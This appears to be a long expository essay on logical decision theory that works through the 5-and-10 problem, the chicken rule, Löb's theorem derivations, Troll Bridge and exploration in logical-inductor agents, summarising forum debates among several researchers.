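People have rediscovered the idea in other forms. *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, a forum post from 2018, starts from an agent that looks for a provable table of payoffs, one for each action, and acts on the first table it finds. This agent can wrongly act on the table "5 for the $5, 0 for the $10". A fellow student of the post's author suggested that the agent should instead collect every provable table, find each action's highest payoff across the tables, and choose the action for which that payoff is highest.

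The correct table is among those the agent finds, so it values the $10 at 10 or more. To choose the $5, it would need a provable table that values the $5 at 10 or more too. But if it took the $5 it would get 5, so that table would be wrong about the action the agent took, and a sound logic can't prove such a table.

Slepnev recognised his own oracle agent in this and added that he and others had since found the chicken rule unnecessary. He thought the approach had gone about as far as it could. The real world looks less like a formula of provability logic than like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. He thought decision theories would have to work in a world of that kind.

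Dropping the explicit rule also requires a highest possible payoff. An agent proposed for unlimited payoffs shows why. It considers all theorems of the form "if I take action a, I get at least u" and takes the action with the highest u, or returns an error if there is no highest u. If PA proves that this agent returns an error, then PA proves that it takes no action, and so proves every theorem of this form, for every u. There is then no highest u, so the agent returns an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent returns an error, and the agent does return one. Wei Dai had hoped to avoid the chicken rule, but couldn't see how to fix this without adding something equivalent.

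### Costs to the agent's knowledge of itself

Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the rule fully satisfactory, because an agent that follows it seems to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. The explicit rule works by ensuring that PA can never prove which action the agent takes, even when the choice is obvious. Anyone who trusts PA can see that the agent with the rule takes the $10 note, but the agent itself can't prove it.

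That could matter for an agent that has to plan ahead, because a plan normally relies on some idea of what one will do later. An agent with the rule can still reason about each possible action separately, but it can't prove which one it will take. The version without an explicit step does somewhat better, since it can sometimes prove that it will take the best action.

Benson-Tilsen also doubts that an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The agent might see the rule as a risk, because when the rule applies, the agent takes an action without considering its utility. If PA is sound, the rule never applies, but the agent can't prove that it won't. As far as the agent can tell, the rule might one day make it do something terrible. The rule's benefit is that it prevents spurious proofs, but to recognize this benefit, the agent would have to reason about what can't be proved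 in PA, and PA is poorly suited to that. This doesn't prove that an agent would delete the rule, and Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open.

He offers his theorem as some evidence that agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may be unable to avoid the sacrifice. He takes this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic and have not yet worked out what they will do. Such agents need other forms of the rule, which have their own difficulties.

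### What the agent imagines when it considers an action it won't take

The chicken rule ensures that PA never proves "A() ≠ a" for any action a, so we can add "A() = a" to PA without creating a contradiction. Each action then has a consistent theory of what happens if the agent takes it, and this theory could serve as the counterfactual world. Nesov at first thought that this had solved a long-standing problem.

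He then decided that the construction was less interesting than it seemed. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse would give something similar, but it would require finding every place where the world depends on the agent, which was the problem the theory was meant to solve.

Benja Fallenstein used models of PA to examine more closely what these counterfactual worlds contain. A model of PA is a collection of objects in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but there are also nonstandard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra "numbers" larger than all of them. PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in all models of PA.

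When the agent proves "A() = a → U() = u", the world returns u in every model in which the agent takes a. These models include the ordinary natural numbers if a is the action the agent actually takes; otherwise, they are all nonstandard.

The agent can take a different action in a nonstandard model, even though its code is the same, because the oracle's answers can be different there. One of the model's extra numbers can count as the code of a proof, even though it doesn't code a proof that anybody could write down.

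Suppose the agent really takes action 1, having found a payoff for each action, and consider a model in which it takes action 2. Every real proof still exists in that model, so PA still proves the same payoffs there. If the model contained no proof that the agent avoids one of its actions, it would also contain no proof of a different payoff for either action, so the agent would make the same comparison and take action 1. The chicken rule must therefore have made the agent take action 2 in this model, which it does only if the model contains a "proof" that the agent doesn't take action 2.

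When the agent asks what would happen if it took the other action, it considers worlds in which PA "proves" that it doesn't take that action, so the chicken rule makes it take the action. This is an odd way to read the question, because someone wondering what would happen if they took both boxes isn't usually asking what would happen if arithmetic went wrong and they took both boxes as a result.

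The oddity makes a difference when the payoff depends on how the agent comes to act, but not in Newcomb's problem or the 5-and-10 problem, where the payoff depends only on the action.

### Two agents that differ only in the order of their checks

Two agents that follow the chicken rule play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Their programs differ only in step 1, where A() first checks whether PA proves that A() won't cooperate, and B() first checks whether PA proves that B() won't defect.

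The order of the checks matters in some nonstandard models, even though neither check ever succeeds if PA is sound. In these models, PA is "inconsistent" and every statement has a proof, so both agents act on their first check. A() then cooperates and B() defects, which undermines the expectation that both agents would reason that they are practically the same program and cooperate.

PA can prove only what is true in every model, so it can't prove "if A() cooperates, B() cooperates". It also can't prove "if A() cooperates, A() gets 2", because A() gets 0 in this model. The only payoff PA could still prove for cooperating is 0, so A() doesn't cooperate. An irrelevant difference in the code therefore blocks the reasoning that lets identical programs cooperate.

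Wei Dai asked whether the agents could keep the order of actions from mattering by going through all of PA's theorems and acting on the first one that rules out an action, instead of checking the actions one at a time. The reply was that order still matters if the two agents go through the theorems in different orders, unless PA can prove that both would reach the same action first. In any version of the design, the agent's reasoning has to fit the models in which everything is provable, because PA never proves anything that is false in those models.

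In the discussion under *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, Slepnev accepts a similar limit for agents without an explicit rule. He expects two such agents with different goals to be unpredictable to each other, so neither finds enough provable payoffs to make a choice. He says the design is suitable only for a single player.

### An example where the rule loses payoff

A single player can also lose because of what happens in these models. Fallenstein gives an example with two actions, written here with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0:

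```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if A() = 1:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ 1": return 0
        otherwise:              return 10
```

Action 2 always gives the agent 5. Action 1 gives it 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. If PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that takes action 1, so every such agent gets 10. The agent with the chicken rule takes action 2, so it gets only 5.

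Let C be the statement "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1". Fallenstein proves C for the agent that tries the best payoffs first. For the agent with the explicit rule, the derivation is slightly shorter:

1. Suppose that PA proves C. By C and the code of U(), taking action 1 leads to a payoff of 0. So PA also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1, but that PA does not prove "A() ≠ 1". The chicken rule can't be the reason for the agent's choice, so it must have compared payoffs and found that action 1 pays more.
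3. But PA proves 0 for action 1, and it proves no other payoff for it, since two different payoffs would give a proof of "A() ≠ 1". PA also proves 5 for action 2. The comparison favours action 2, so the agent doesn't take action 1, which contradicts the assumption.
4. So if PA proves C and the agent takes action 1, then PA proves "A() ≠ 1". In other words, if PA proves C, then C is true.
5. PA can carry out all of this, so by Löb's theorem it proves C, and therefore also "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

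The agent finds a payoff of 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. A program that returns 1 without doing any reasoning gets 10.

The only models in which this agent takes action 1 are those in which PA "proves" that it doesn't, and U() returns 0 in exactly those models. The agent values action 1 correctly for all the models it considers, but these models are a poor guide to what would happen if it took action 1.

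Fallenstein thinks this failure is more troubling than failure on a problem designed to defeat a particular agent. One can construct such a problem for any agent, for example by rewarding whoever acts differently from that agent. If the targeted agent had acted differently, the problem would have targeted its new choice, so the agent is right to expect a bad payoff from either action. In the example above, however, the agent expects a bad payoff from an action that seems good.

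The agent also gets no warning in Fallenstein's example, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, which is the situation in which the agent is supposed to choose well. In a world that rewards action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 when it isn't, by contrast, PA can't prove a payoff for either action, so the agent can tell that something is wrong.

A defender of the agent could reply that the problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent and not only on what the agent does. That is true of the program, but if PA is sound, an agent that acts in the real world gets 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, whatever PA proves. The defender could also say that the agent would be wrong to expect 10, because "A() = 1 → U() = 0" is a theorem. But the agent doesn't take action 1, so this implication would be true whatever action 1 was worth. Most people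 would say that taking action 1 would have brought 10, and the chicken rule was meant to stop the agent from missing such payoffs. In Troll Bridge, an agent with the rule refuses to cross a bridge for a closely related reason.

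## Troll Bridge for agents that act on proofs

An agent can cross a river by taking a bridge or wading through a stream. A troll under the bridge blows it up with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, wading through the stream is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

Abram Demski set out this problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019). He credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks, without being sure, that the troll was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's idea. Eisenstat had already published the example without a troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, to refute a conjecture about judging counterfactuals by the length of proofs. (Fallenstein's example from the previous section was another counterexample to it, according to *Proof Length and Logical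 Counterfactuals Revisited*.)

For an agent that acts on PA proofs, the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea, so an agent relying on one would have a worthless reason to cross. Here are the two programs, with "stay" for staying off the bridge:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross:                        return 10
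    otherwise:                             return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10":  return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":  return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":   return stay
    otherwise:                             return stay
```

The agent is the one from the previous section that tries the best payoffs first, so it plays chicken without an explicit rule.

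If PA is consistent, the troll never does anything, and a program that returns "cross" gets 10. The agent above does not cross, and PA proves that the bridge explodes if the agent crosses.

### The derivation

Let C be the statement "A() = cross → U() = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
2. Only two lines of the agent's program return "cross". So PA proves either that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
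3. U() can't return two different values. Whichever of these PA proves, it can combine it with C to prove "A() ≠ cross".
4. PA therefore also proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", since the "if" part is false, and it proves that this proof exists. PA can see from the first line of the program that the agent crosses if there is such a proof. So PA proves "A() = cross".
5. PA has now proved both "A() ≠ cross" and "A() = cross", so PA is inconsistent.
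6. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.
7. Now drop the assumption that the agent crosses. Steps 2 to 6 show that if PA proves C, then crossing implies a payoff of −10. That is □C → C.
8. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

The agent therefore doesn't cross if PA is consistent, and it gets 0. To cross, it would need a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0, and such a proof together with C would make PA inconsistent, as in steps 3 to 5.

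Demski's post goes straight from step 2 to the conclusion that PA is inconsistent. This puzzled some readers, because two conflicting payoffs for crossing seem to show only that the agent doesn't cross. One of them worked out the missing step in the comments. It depends on the agent playing chicken, which means that a proof that it doesn't cross gives it a reason to cross.

Stuart Armstrong found a more serious gap. Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, but the theorem requires PA to prove □C → C without extra assumptions. To see why, take the assumption "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that PA is consistent. If Löb's theorem worked inside assumptions, we could derive 0 = 1 from this one, and PA would refute its own consistency. The derivation above avoids the problem by using the theorem only after step 7, which drops the assumption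 that the agent crosses. It can drop this assumption because C already contains it as a condition.

Step 5 derives the statement "PA is inconsistent", which can be added to PA without creating a contradiction. The statement leads to −10 only because the troll reacts to it. The derivation therefore doesn't rely on the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. If it did, we could use the same steps to prove that crossing implies 1 = 2, and we can't.

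Eisenstat's original argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead, and it may make clearer why the result holds. His agent chooses between a safe action that yields 5 and a risky one that yields 10 or 0, and it takes the risky action only if it finds a proof that this yields 10. In terms of the bridge, suppose that the agent crosses and the bridge holds. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise the bridge would have exploded. The agent must also have found a proof that crossing yields 10, and PA can prove from this that the agent crosses. So PA proves that the agent crosses and gets 10, and because PA is consistent, adding "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" to it creates no contradiction.

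But the argument started from that same statement. PA with the statement added as an axiom would therefore prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. So the statement contradicts PA, and PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge doesn't hold.

### The decision and the reasoning behind it

Demski doesn't blame the agent for staying off the bridge. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove, so an agent that takes risks only when it can prove they will pay off has to use the stream.

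The way the agent reaches its conclusion looks wrong to him. PA can't prove that the bridge is safe or that it is unsafe, so one would expect the agent to be unsure what happens if it crosses. Instead it is certain that the bridge would explode. Eisenstat makes the same complaint. He would accept an account of the counterfactual that gave each outcome some probability, but he finds it surprising that any account would make the less intuitive outcome certain.

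Unlike in the 5-and-10 problem, this certainty doesn't come from a proof that the agent won't take the action. PA doesn't prove that the agent won't cross, so the chicken rule has worked as intended. The agent crosses in some models of PA, but PA is "inconsistent" in all of them, so the bridge explodes. Fallenstein's example fails in the same way.

Armstrong questions whether we know anything about the agent's counterfactual reasoning. Löb's theorem shows that a proof of C exists, but not what the proof looks like or which possibilities it covers. Demski answers that this agent decides by looking at the provable consequences of its actions, so those consequences are its counterfactuals, however PA proves them.

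### Does crossing make arithmetic inconsistent?

The commenter Gurkenglas thinks the agent's reasoning seems sane when put into words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it proved that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

There are good reasons to accept this. The agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, since only an inconsistent PA would prove that crossing yields 10. Someone who knew the agent's program and saw it step onto the bridge should therefore conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. Another commenter defends the agent with this point, saying that it reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is. The agent is hardly at fault if it requires logical certainty and none is available.

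Demski replies that an agent that reasons this way treats the consistency of PA as something it can control. The agent reasons that PA is inconsistent if it crosses the bridge but may well be consistent if it stays off. But the consistency of PA is a fact about arithmetic, which crossing a bridge doesn't change.

Gurkenglas doesn't see how the agent controls whether PA is consistent, and compares it to someone who jumps off a roof if and only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise. Does that person choose whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump? Demski replies that the agent acts as if it had this control, because it picks an action by looking at what each action implies, and crossing implies that PA is inconsistent. He says he isn't attributing any opinion about causes to the agent. Causal decision theorists make a similar criticism of evidential decision theory, that it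 acts as if correlation were causation, and evidential decision theorists don't accept that description either.

A third commenter argues that the implication is right for somebody watching the agent to use, but wrong for the agent to use when deciding what to do. The reason given is that the agent's behaviour depends on whether its logic is consistent, but the logic's consistency doesn't depend on what the agent does. Demski agrees.

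Eisenstat traces the problem to the step where the derivation assumes that the agent crosses and infers that its proof search must have succeeded. He calls this reasoning "causally backwards", since the search is what causes the agent to cross. The inference is logically valid, but he doesn't think it is what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed. For ordinary causes, a standard way to avoid such inferences is to cut the links in a causal diagram between an event and its causes, change the event, and let only its effects change. Eisenstat says that there is no good equivalent yet for logical facts.

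Gurkenglas suggests one could try to build an equivalent by giving logic an ordering that records which statements bring about which others. The agent would then accept a proof about a payoff only if the proof showed that its action brings about the payoff. He also worries that a ban on backward reasoning would forbid too much. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might think, "If I cross, I must have proved that the bridge is safe, so it is safe, so I'll cross." By Löb's theorem this bridge is safe, and the agent gets the right answer by reasoning backwards from its action.

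The reply is that the agent doesn't need to reason backwards here, since it can prove that the bridge is safe without mentioning its own action. A bridge that is safe if and only if the agent's program would decide to cross looks more like Newcomb's problem, where we do want the agent to treat the prediction as depending on its choice, but "if and only if" is too weak to express that dependence. It also holds when the bridge is unsafe and the agent isn't going to cross, because both sides are false, and in that case staying off the bridge is still correct.

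One commenter instead accepts the accusation, at least for the sake of argument, and writes a speech in which the agent says that of course it can control whether PA is consistent, just as everything else can. If someone using PA saw a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent. Likewise, if the agent's code implies that it won't take an action and it takes the action anyway, the agent makes PA inconsistent. The agent says people find this absurd only because they don't really believe that their logic might be inconsistent.

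Demski thinks this confuses two kinds of doubt. PA proves that no statement is both true and false, so an agent that uses PA is certain that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling. It can't be certain that PA is consistent, because that is a claim about which proofs exist. The other commenter isn't convinced that this distinction means much to an agent that can reason only in PA. Demski objects that it is absurd to be sure the bridge will collapse, particularly when in some sense one is sure only because one is sure, and that agents who think this way do badly. He does not find it absurd in itself to say that an agent could control the consistency of PA by doing something PA proves it won't do.

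He reports that other defenders of proof-based decision theory also think it makes perfect sense for the agent to see itself as controlling PA's consistency in this problem, and so consider the problem unfair. He thinks whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether that view is unreasonable.

The case for calling the refusal to cross unreasonable seems stronger the more the agent wants to know what crossing would cause rather than what it would reveal. Crossing is linked to inconsistency only because this particular program crosses only if PA is inconsistent. If a program that always crosses took its place, PA would be as consistent as before and the bridge would hold. However, a defender can object that this comparison is about a different program, while the agent was asking about itself.

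### The Smoking Lesion

The Smoking Lesion, a problem philosophers have long argued about, has a similar structure. Smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that both causes cancer and makes them likely to smoke. Someone who would enjoy smoking doesn't know whether they have the lesion. In the usual version of the problem, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Most people find this silly, since a person who has the lesion has it whether they smoke or not.

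Demski compares the lesion to a different hidden defect, an inconsistent logic. Inconsistency would lead the agent to cross and make the troll blow up the bridge, just as the lesion leads people to smoke and causes cancer. In both problems, the agent avoids an action because taking it would be a sign of the defect.

He thinks the two agents resemble each other because both treat their own action as if they had observed it. An evidential agent adds "I do this" to its beliefs, and a proof-based agent adds it to its axioms. An agent that observed itself crossing would learn something alarming about PA, and the proof-based agent takes this into account before it acts.

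Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he isn't generally satisfied with how philosophers set up the original. The two problems differ in one way that matters for the argument about circularity. The description of the Smoking Lesion includes the connection between smoking and the lesion, but the agent in Troll Bridge isn't told that only inconsistent agents cross. That is true because of how the agent decides, which includes its certainty about the explosion.

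The analogy also can't settle whether the agent is wrong, since someone who is happy to refuse the cigarette can also be happy to refuse the bridge. Demski says that readers probably shouldn't be convinced by the analogy until they have seen an agent that really uses evidential decision theory fail Troll Bridge.

### Changing the agent's program

Armstrong is suspicious of how much the result depends on the agent's code. Step 2 of the derivation relies on the fact that if the agent crosses, it must have found a proof, because it stays off the bridge when it finds none. If the last line of the code were "otherwise: return cross", the agent could cross without having proved anything, and Armstrong says the argument would fail.

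The change makes no difference for the program printed above. PA proves from the code of U() that staying yields 0, so the agent never reaches its last line. The objection does apply to agents that look for fewer theorems. Eisenstat's agent looks only for a proof that the risky action yields 10, and otherwise takes the safe one. If we make the risky action its default, it takes that action whether or not it finds a proof, and gets 10.

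Demski has two replies. First, if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, somebody has to know in advance how to choose it, and he doesn't see how they could. Second, he thinks the troll can be changed to match. The new troll would blow up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses because it reached its last line, which is another dumb reason to cross. He expects the agent to conclude again that crossing leads to an explosion, though he notes that he had not checked the proof in detail.

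For the modified version of Eisenstat's agent, PA does prove that the new troll blows up the bridge. But the agent still crosses by default, and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent was right to expect crossing to go badly, so the example is a weak objection to its reasoning.

Armstrong then proposed a more general agent, which handles any finite list of payoffs in the same way as the program above. He thought the derivation would fail for this agent too. Demski showed how to carry it out, and Armstrong agreed that he had been wrong. Armstrong had said that it doesn't matter which action the agent checks first, and Demski, after working through the extra cases, also thought the proof continued as usual.

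The order does matter, though. Suppose that at each payoff the agent checks staying before crossing. It then crosses only if PA doesn't prove that staying pays 10. An inconsistent PA would prove that, so if this agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge holds. PA can verify this argument, so it proves that crossing pays 10. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that staying pays 10, because if it did, the agent would stay and get 0. So the agent crosses and gets 10.

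Demski's argument for the extra cases does not quite work for this agent. Assuming that PA proves C and that the agent crosses, one can show that PA proves its own inconsistency, which is weaker than showing that PA is inconsistent. The argument does work if the troll instead blows up the bridge whenever PA proves its own inconsistency, and the agent then doesn't cross. If PA is sound, this troll never blows up the bridge either.

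Swapping two checks gets the agent across, but a small change to the troll stops it again. Demski thinks that refitting the troll to the agent is how the problem is supposed to work. A critic chooses a "dumb reason" to suit a particular decision theory, and supporters of that theory should agree that it looks dumb. Someone who thinks that agents should act on proofs ought to agree that an inconsistent logic is a bad reason to cross a bridge.

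If the troll punishes the default action, Demski can no longer object that the agent reasons as if it controlled PA's consistency, but he can still object that it judges crossing to be bad because only a defective agent would cross, and that the argument for this is circular.

### The queen sacrifice

Demski illustrates this circularity with a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by moving their queen into danger. The player thinks: "Only poor players move their queen into danger. A poor player would get the next moves wrong. So if I make this move, I'll probably make a mistake and miss the checkmate." They reject the move and so miss the checkmate.

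Demski thinks that this is backwards. A player has to work out where a move leads before deciding whether only a poor player would make it. Otherwise they might avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because they avoid it. He would likewise have the agent work out what happens if it crosses the bridge without assuming that it must be insane to cross.

Gurkenglas isn't persuaded that the chess player is making a mistake. A player with evidence of a forced checkmate but no proof may be right to remember that queen sacrifices usually fail. Skill can also vary from day to day. A player whose last few moves were dumb shouldn't rely on playing well for the rest of the game, and can work this out in advance and be careful around moves that look especially good to someone having a bad day. Gurkenglas asks for a game resembling chess in which an agent that requires proof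 rejects a good sacrifice and scores worse than some other agent. Demski offers a version in which the opponent is the troll and lets a strategy succeed only if the player chose it for a smart reason. This restates Troll Bridge with chess pieces, and Demski guesses that it isn't what Gurkenglas wants.

Demski then concedes that it makes perfect sense to expect more bad moves from oneself after making a move that looks dumb. He adds that this expectation is therefore not an example of any mistake in the Troll Bridge reasoning, and that if the two are as similar as he had suggested, the Troll Bridge reasoning makes sense as well.

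He still defends a narrower claim, that the inference is wrong if the move looks dumb only because the player expects to play badly after making it. The player then has no independent reason to think the move is bad. It is dumb because it leads to a bad outcome, it leads to a bad outcome because bad moves will follow, and bad moves will follow because it is dumb. He admits that he has no natural example of anyone reasoning like this. Most chess players who distrust a queen sacrifice have independent evidence, because they have seen other queen sacrifices fail.

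Demski can see an argument that the proof-based agent has an independent reason of that kind. It can't prove that the bridge is safe, and it never takes a risk without proof, so it already knows that it would cross only if something had gone wrong with its logic. That would make it more like the sensible chess player than the crazy one, and Demski says he could see himself coming to this view. He suggests concentrating on agents that use probabilities, because they can cross as a calculated risk and so lack this independent reason.

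## Troll Bridge for agents that use probabilities and explore

According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses probabilities stays off the bridge, however confident it is that PA is consistent. But it should cross if it thinks PA is very probably consistent, because it doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe.

### Why conditioning needs a chicken rule

This agent values an action by its expected utility conditional on taking it, which is undefined if the agent gives the action probability zero. One remedy is a chicken rule that makes the agent take any action to which it gives probability zero. Like the proof-based chicken rule, this rule never applies if the agent never gives probability zero to something true.

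Very small action probabilities also make conditional probabilities unreliable, because conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that this magnifies errors. Suppose the agent's probability for "I take this action and get this payoff" is off by 0.001. If it takes the action half the time, the conditional probability is off by 0.002. If it takes the action one time in a thousand, the conditional probability can be off by 1, which makes it worthless.

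Experience normally corrects a bad estimate, but an agent gets no experience of an action it never takes. Garrabrant gives a severe example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, using an agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it hasn't had time to prove or refute, such as a claim about what a long program returns. It simulates a betting market in which the traders are programs, and each contract pays 1 if a certain statement is true and nothing if it is false. The contract's price is the statement's probability. Every day a theorem prover settles more statements and the contracts on them pay out, so traders who bet well have more money to move later prices. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with reasonable computing time can make unlimited profits while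 risking a limited amount. A trader could profit from any lasting pattern that the prices didn't reflect, so the prices come to reflect these patterns, often long before the prover settles the statements.

### A trader who never loses

Garrabrant's agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking that action, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. With at least one logical inductor, the agent keeps taking the 5 instead of learning to take the 10.

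In this inductor, one trader starts with most of the money. It spends all of it on conditional contracts, which the market cancels if their condition turns out to be false. The trader bets that the agent gets 5 if it takes the 5, and that it gets, say, 0 if it takes the 10. No other trader is rich enough to move these prices much, so the agent takes the 5. The first bet was accurate, and the market cancels the second because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day. (This assumes that the prover settles each day's result before the next day's betting. If the prover is slower, the trader can play the same trick on days that are further apart.)

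A reader suggested adding rich traders who bet that the agent might take either action, to keep either action's probability from falling below some small number. The reply was that this wouldn't cost the dishonest trader anything. Its bet on the 10 loses money only on days when the agent takes the 10, however likely the market thought that was.

The construction shows that some logical inductors fail in this way, not that all of them do. The same discussion contains a repair for this particular problem. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 10" has a short proof, so the trader can't push down the price of the 10 if the inductor gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and keeps its probabilities consistent with simple logic. The reply was that the example is an illustration, and that the real interest is in problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise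 from experience. The repair also makes the agent's expectations follow proofs, which is the property that Troll Bridge relies on.

### Four forms of the chicken rule

Garrabrant's own remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action whatever its estimated value. This looks quite different from a rule about proofs, but Demski connects the two through a series of four rules. Under each of them the agent takes an action

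1. if it proves that it won't take the action;
2. if it gives the action probability zero;
3. if it gives the action a probability below some small number ε (epsilon);
4. at random, with probability ε.

If an agent gives probability zero to exactly the statements its logic refutes, then proving that it won't take an action is equivalent to giving that action probability zero. Raising the threshold from zero to ε extends the chicken rule to actions the agent takes so rarely that its conditional estimates for them are probably bad. An agent with this threshold does something else whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do, so its own probabilities act as a source of randomness that it can't predict, whereas random exploration gets its randomness from outside the agent.

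The rules about proofs and about experience also have similar purposes. Playing chicken with proofs guarantees that, for each action, the agent's beliefs have a model in which it takes that action, so it can reason about all its actions. Exploring lets the agent learn about all its actions by guaranteeing that it has tried each one.

With exploration, Garrabrant's agent takes the 10 on all but a small fraction of days. But an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes explore a disastrous action. A subtler problem is that the agent can now take an action either by exploring it or by choosing it, and the two can have different consequences. Suppose the agent gets a large bonus for being predicted to take the 5, and the predictor is the inductor that the agent itself uses. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring the 10 doesn't reduce the bonus. On exploration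 days, the 10 always pays more than the 5. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 almost every day, the inductor learns to predict this, and the agent loses the bonus. The agent's correct conclusion about exploring the 10 didn't apply to taking the 10 as a policy.

### The derivation with probabilities

Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability zero to everything that PA refutes. This is unrealistic, since it would have to know all the consequences of PA's axioms, but it makes the argument simpler. Here P stands for the agent's probabilities:

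```
A():
    if P(A() = cross) = 0: return cross
    if P(A() = stay) = 0:  return stay
    otherwise: return the action with the higher conditional
               expectation, or stay if they are equal

U():
    if A() = cross and P(A() = cross) = 0: return -10
    if A() = cross:                        return 10
    otherwise:                             return 0
```

The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross. This condition also covers the case where PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent PA refutes everything, so the agent would give everything probability zero, including crossing.

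As before, let C be the statement "A() = cross → U() = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
2. If P(A() = cross) is above zero, the agent can condition on crossing. PA refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10", so the agent gives this probability zero. Its conditional expectation for crossing is therefore −10.
3. The code of U() shows that staying pays 0. So the agent either compares −10 with 0 and stays, or gives staying probability zero and stays because of its second line. Both contradict the assumption that it crosses.
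4. So P(A() = cross) is zero, and the agent crossed because of its first line. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
5. Now drop the assumption that the agent crosses. If PA proves C, then crossing implies a payoff of −10, which is □C → C.
6. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. Only the chicken rule could still make it cross. If the agent assigns positive probability to everything PA doesn't refute, the rule applies only if PA proves that the agent won't cross, which can't happen if PA is sound.

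The details of the code matter less here than they did for the proof-based agent. Swapping the first two lines doesn't make this agent cross, because the troll reacts to the chicken rule itself. Demski considers an agent that crosses when the two expectations are equal, and changes the troll to blow up the bridge in that case too. That change is unnecessary with these payoffs, since −10 and 0 are not equal and the original derivation still works.

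### Why the agent's prior makes no difference

Suppose that being blown up has a utility of only −0.000001, while crossing safely still has a utility of 10. If the probability of an explosion is p, crossing has expected utility 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p. This is positive whenever p is less than 10/10.000001, or about 99.99999%, so an agent with any reasonable confidence in its own logic should cross. But the derivation only requires an explosion to be worse than staying, so the agent still stays.

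What happened to its confidence? Suppose that, before considering either action, it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the chicken rule making it cross. An estimate based on this number would value crossing at about 9.999. The agent instead computes

P(cross and explosion) / P(cross).

Because the agent has proved C, it gives probability zero to crossing without an explosion. All the probability it gives to crossing comes from cases in which the chicken rule applies, so the fraction is 0.0001/0.0001, or 1. If the agent were a thousand times more confident in its logic, both numbers would be a thousand times smaller and the fraction would still be 1.

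The answer is correct as a prediction about this agent, which crosses only when the chicken rule makes it. But unlike the proof-based agent, this one has no independent reason to distrust crossing. It would cross for good reasons if it expected crossing to be worthwhile, and it stops expecting this only because of a proof that relies on its response to that same proof. Demski calls this reasoning "absolutely circular". He thinks the agent should accept the risk for some payoffs in which a safe crossing is still best and an explosion still worst.

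One commenter proposes that the agent use the probability it actually gives to PA's consistency, not the one it would have in a world where it crosses. Crossing then gets a sensible value of about 9.999. But the agent no longer evaluates crossing by conditioning on it, so it needs some other account of what would happen if it crossed.

### An agent that explores

Crossing at random to explore may not teach the agent that the bridge holds. The troll objects to crossing for a dumb reason, and a random number generator's output is arguably a dumb reason to cross.

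Let the agent face the bridge repeatedly. In each round it explores with probability ε, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it acts like the previous agent, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring or because of the chicken rule. (Demski's wording is that the troll reacts to exploration or to an inconsistent PA. Naming the chicken rule directly makes the derivation easier to check.)

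Let C(n) be the statement that if the agent crosses in round n, it gets −10.

1. Suppose that PA proves C(n), and that the agent crosses in round n.
2. If it gives crossing a positive probability, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it wouldn't have crossed by comparing them.
3. It must therefore have been exploring, or have given crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases.
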